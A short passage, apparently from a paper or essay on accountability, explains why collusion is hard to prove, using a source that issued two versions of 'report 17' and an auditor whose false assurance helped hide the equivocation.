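Collusion is the hardest cause to prove in full. Treitz's definition of accountability requires a method to identify every smallest group of parties whose violations together caused the harm. It distinguishes two parties who each caused harm separately from two who could only have caused it together. The source could have issued two versions of report 17 without help, so on this definition the source alone caused the equivocation. The auditor's false assurance only helped to hide it. Holding the auditor responsible as well would require a separate rule in the contract against giving assurances about copies it had not checked. Proving that the auditor lied would take further evidence,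 such as its signed receipt for the "three failures" version.
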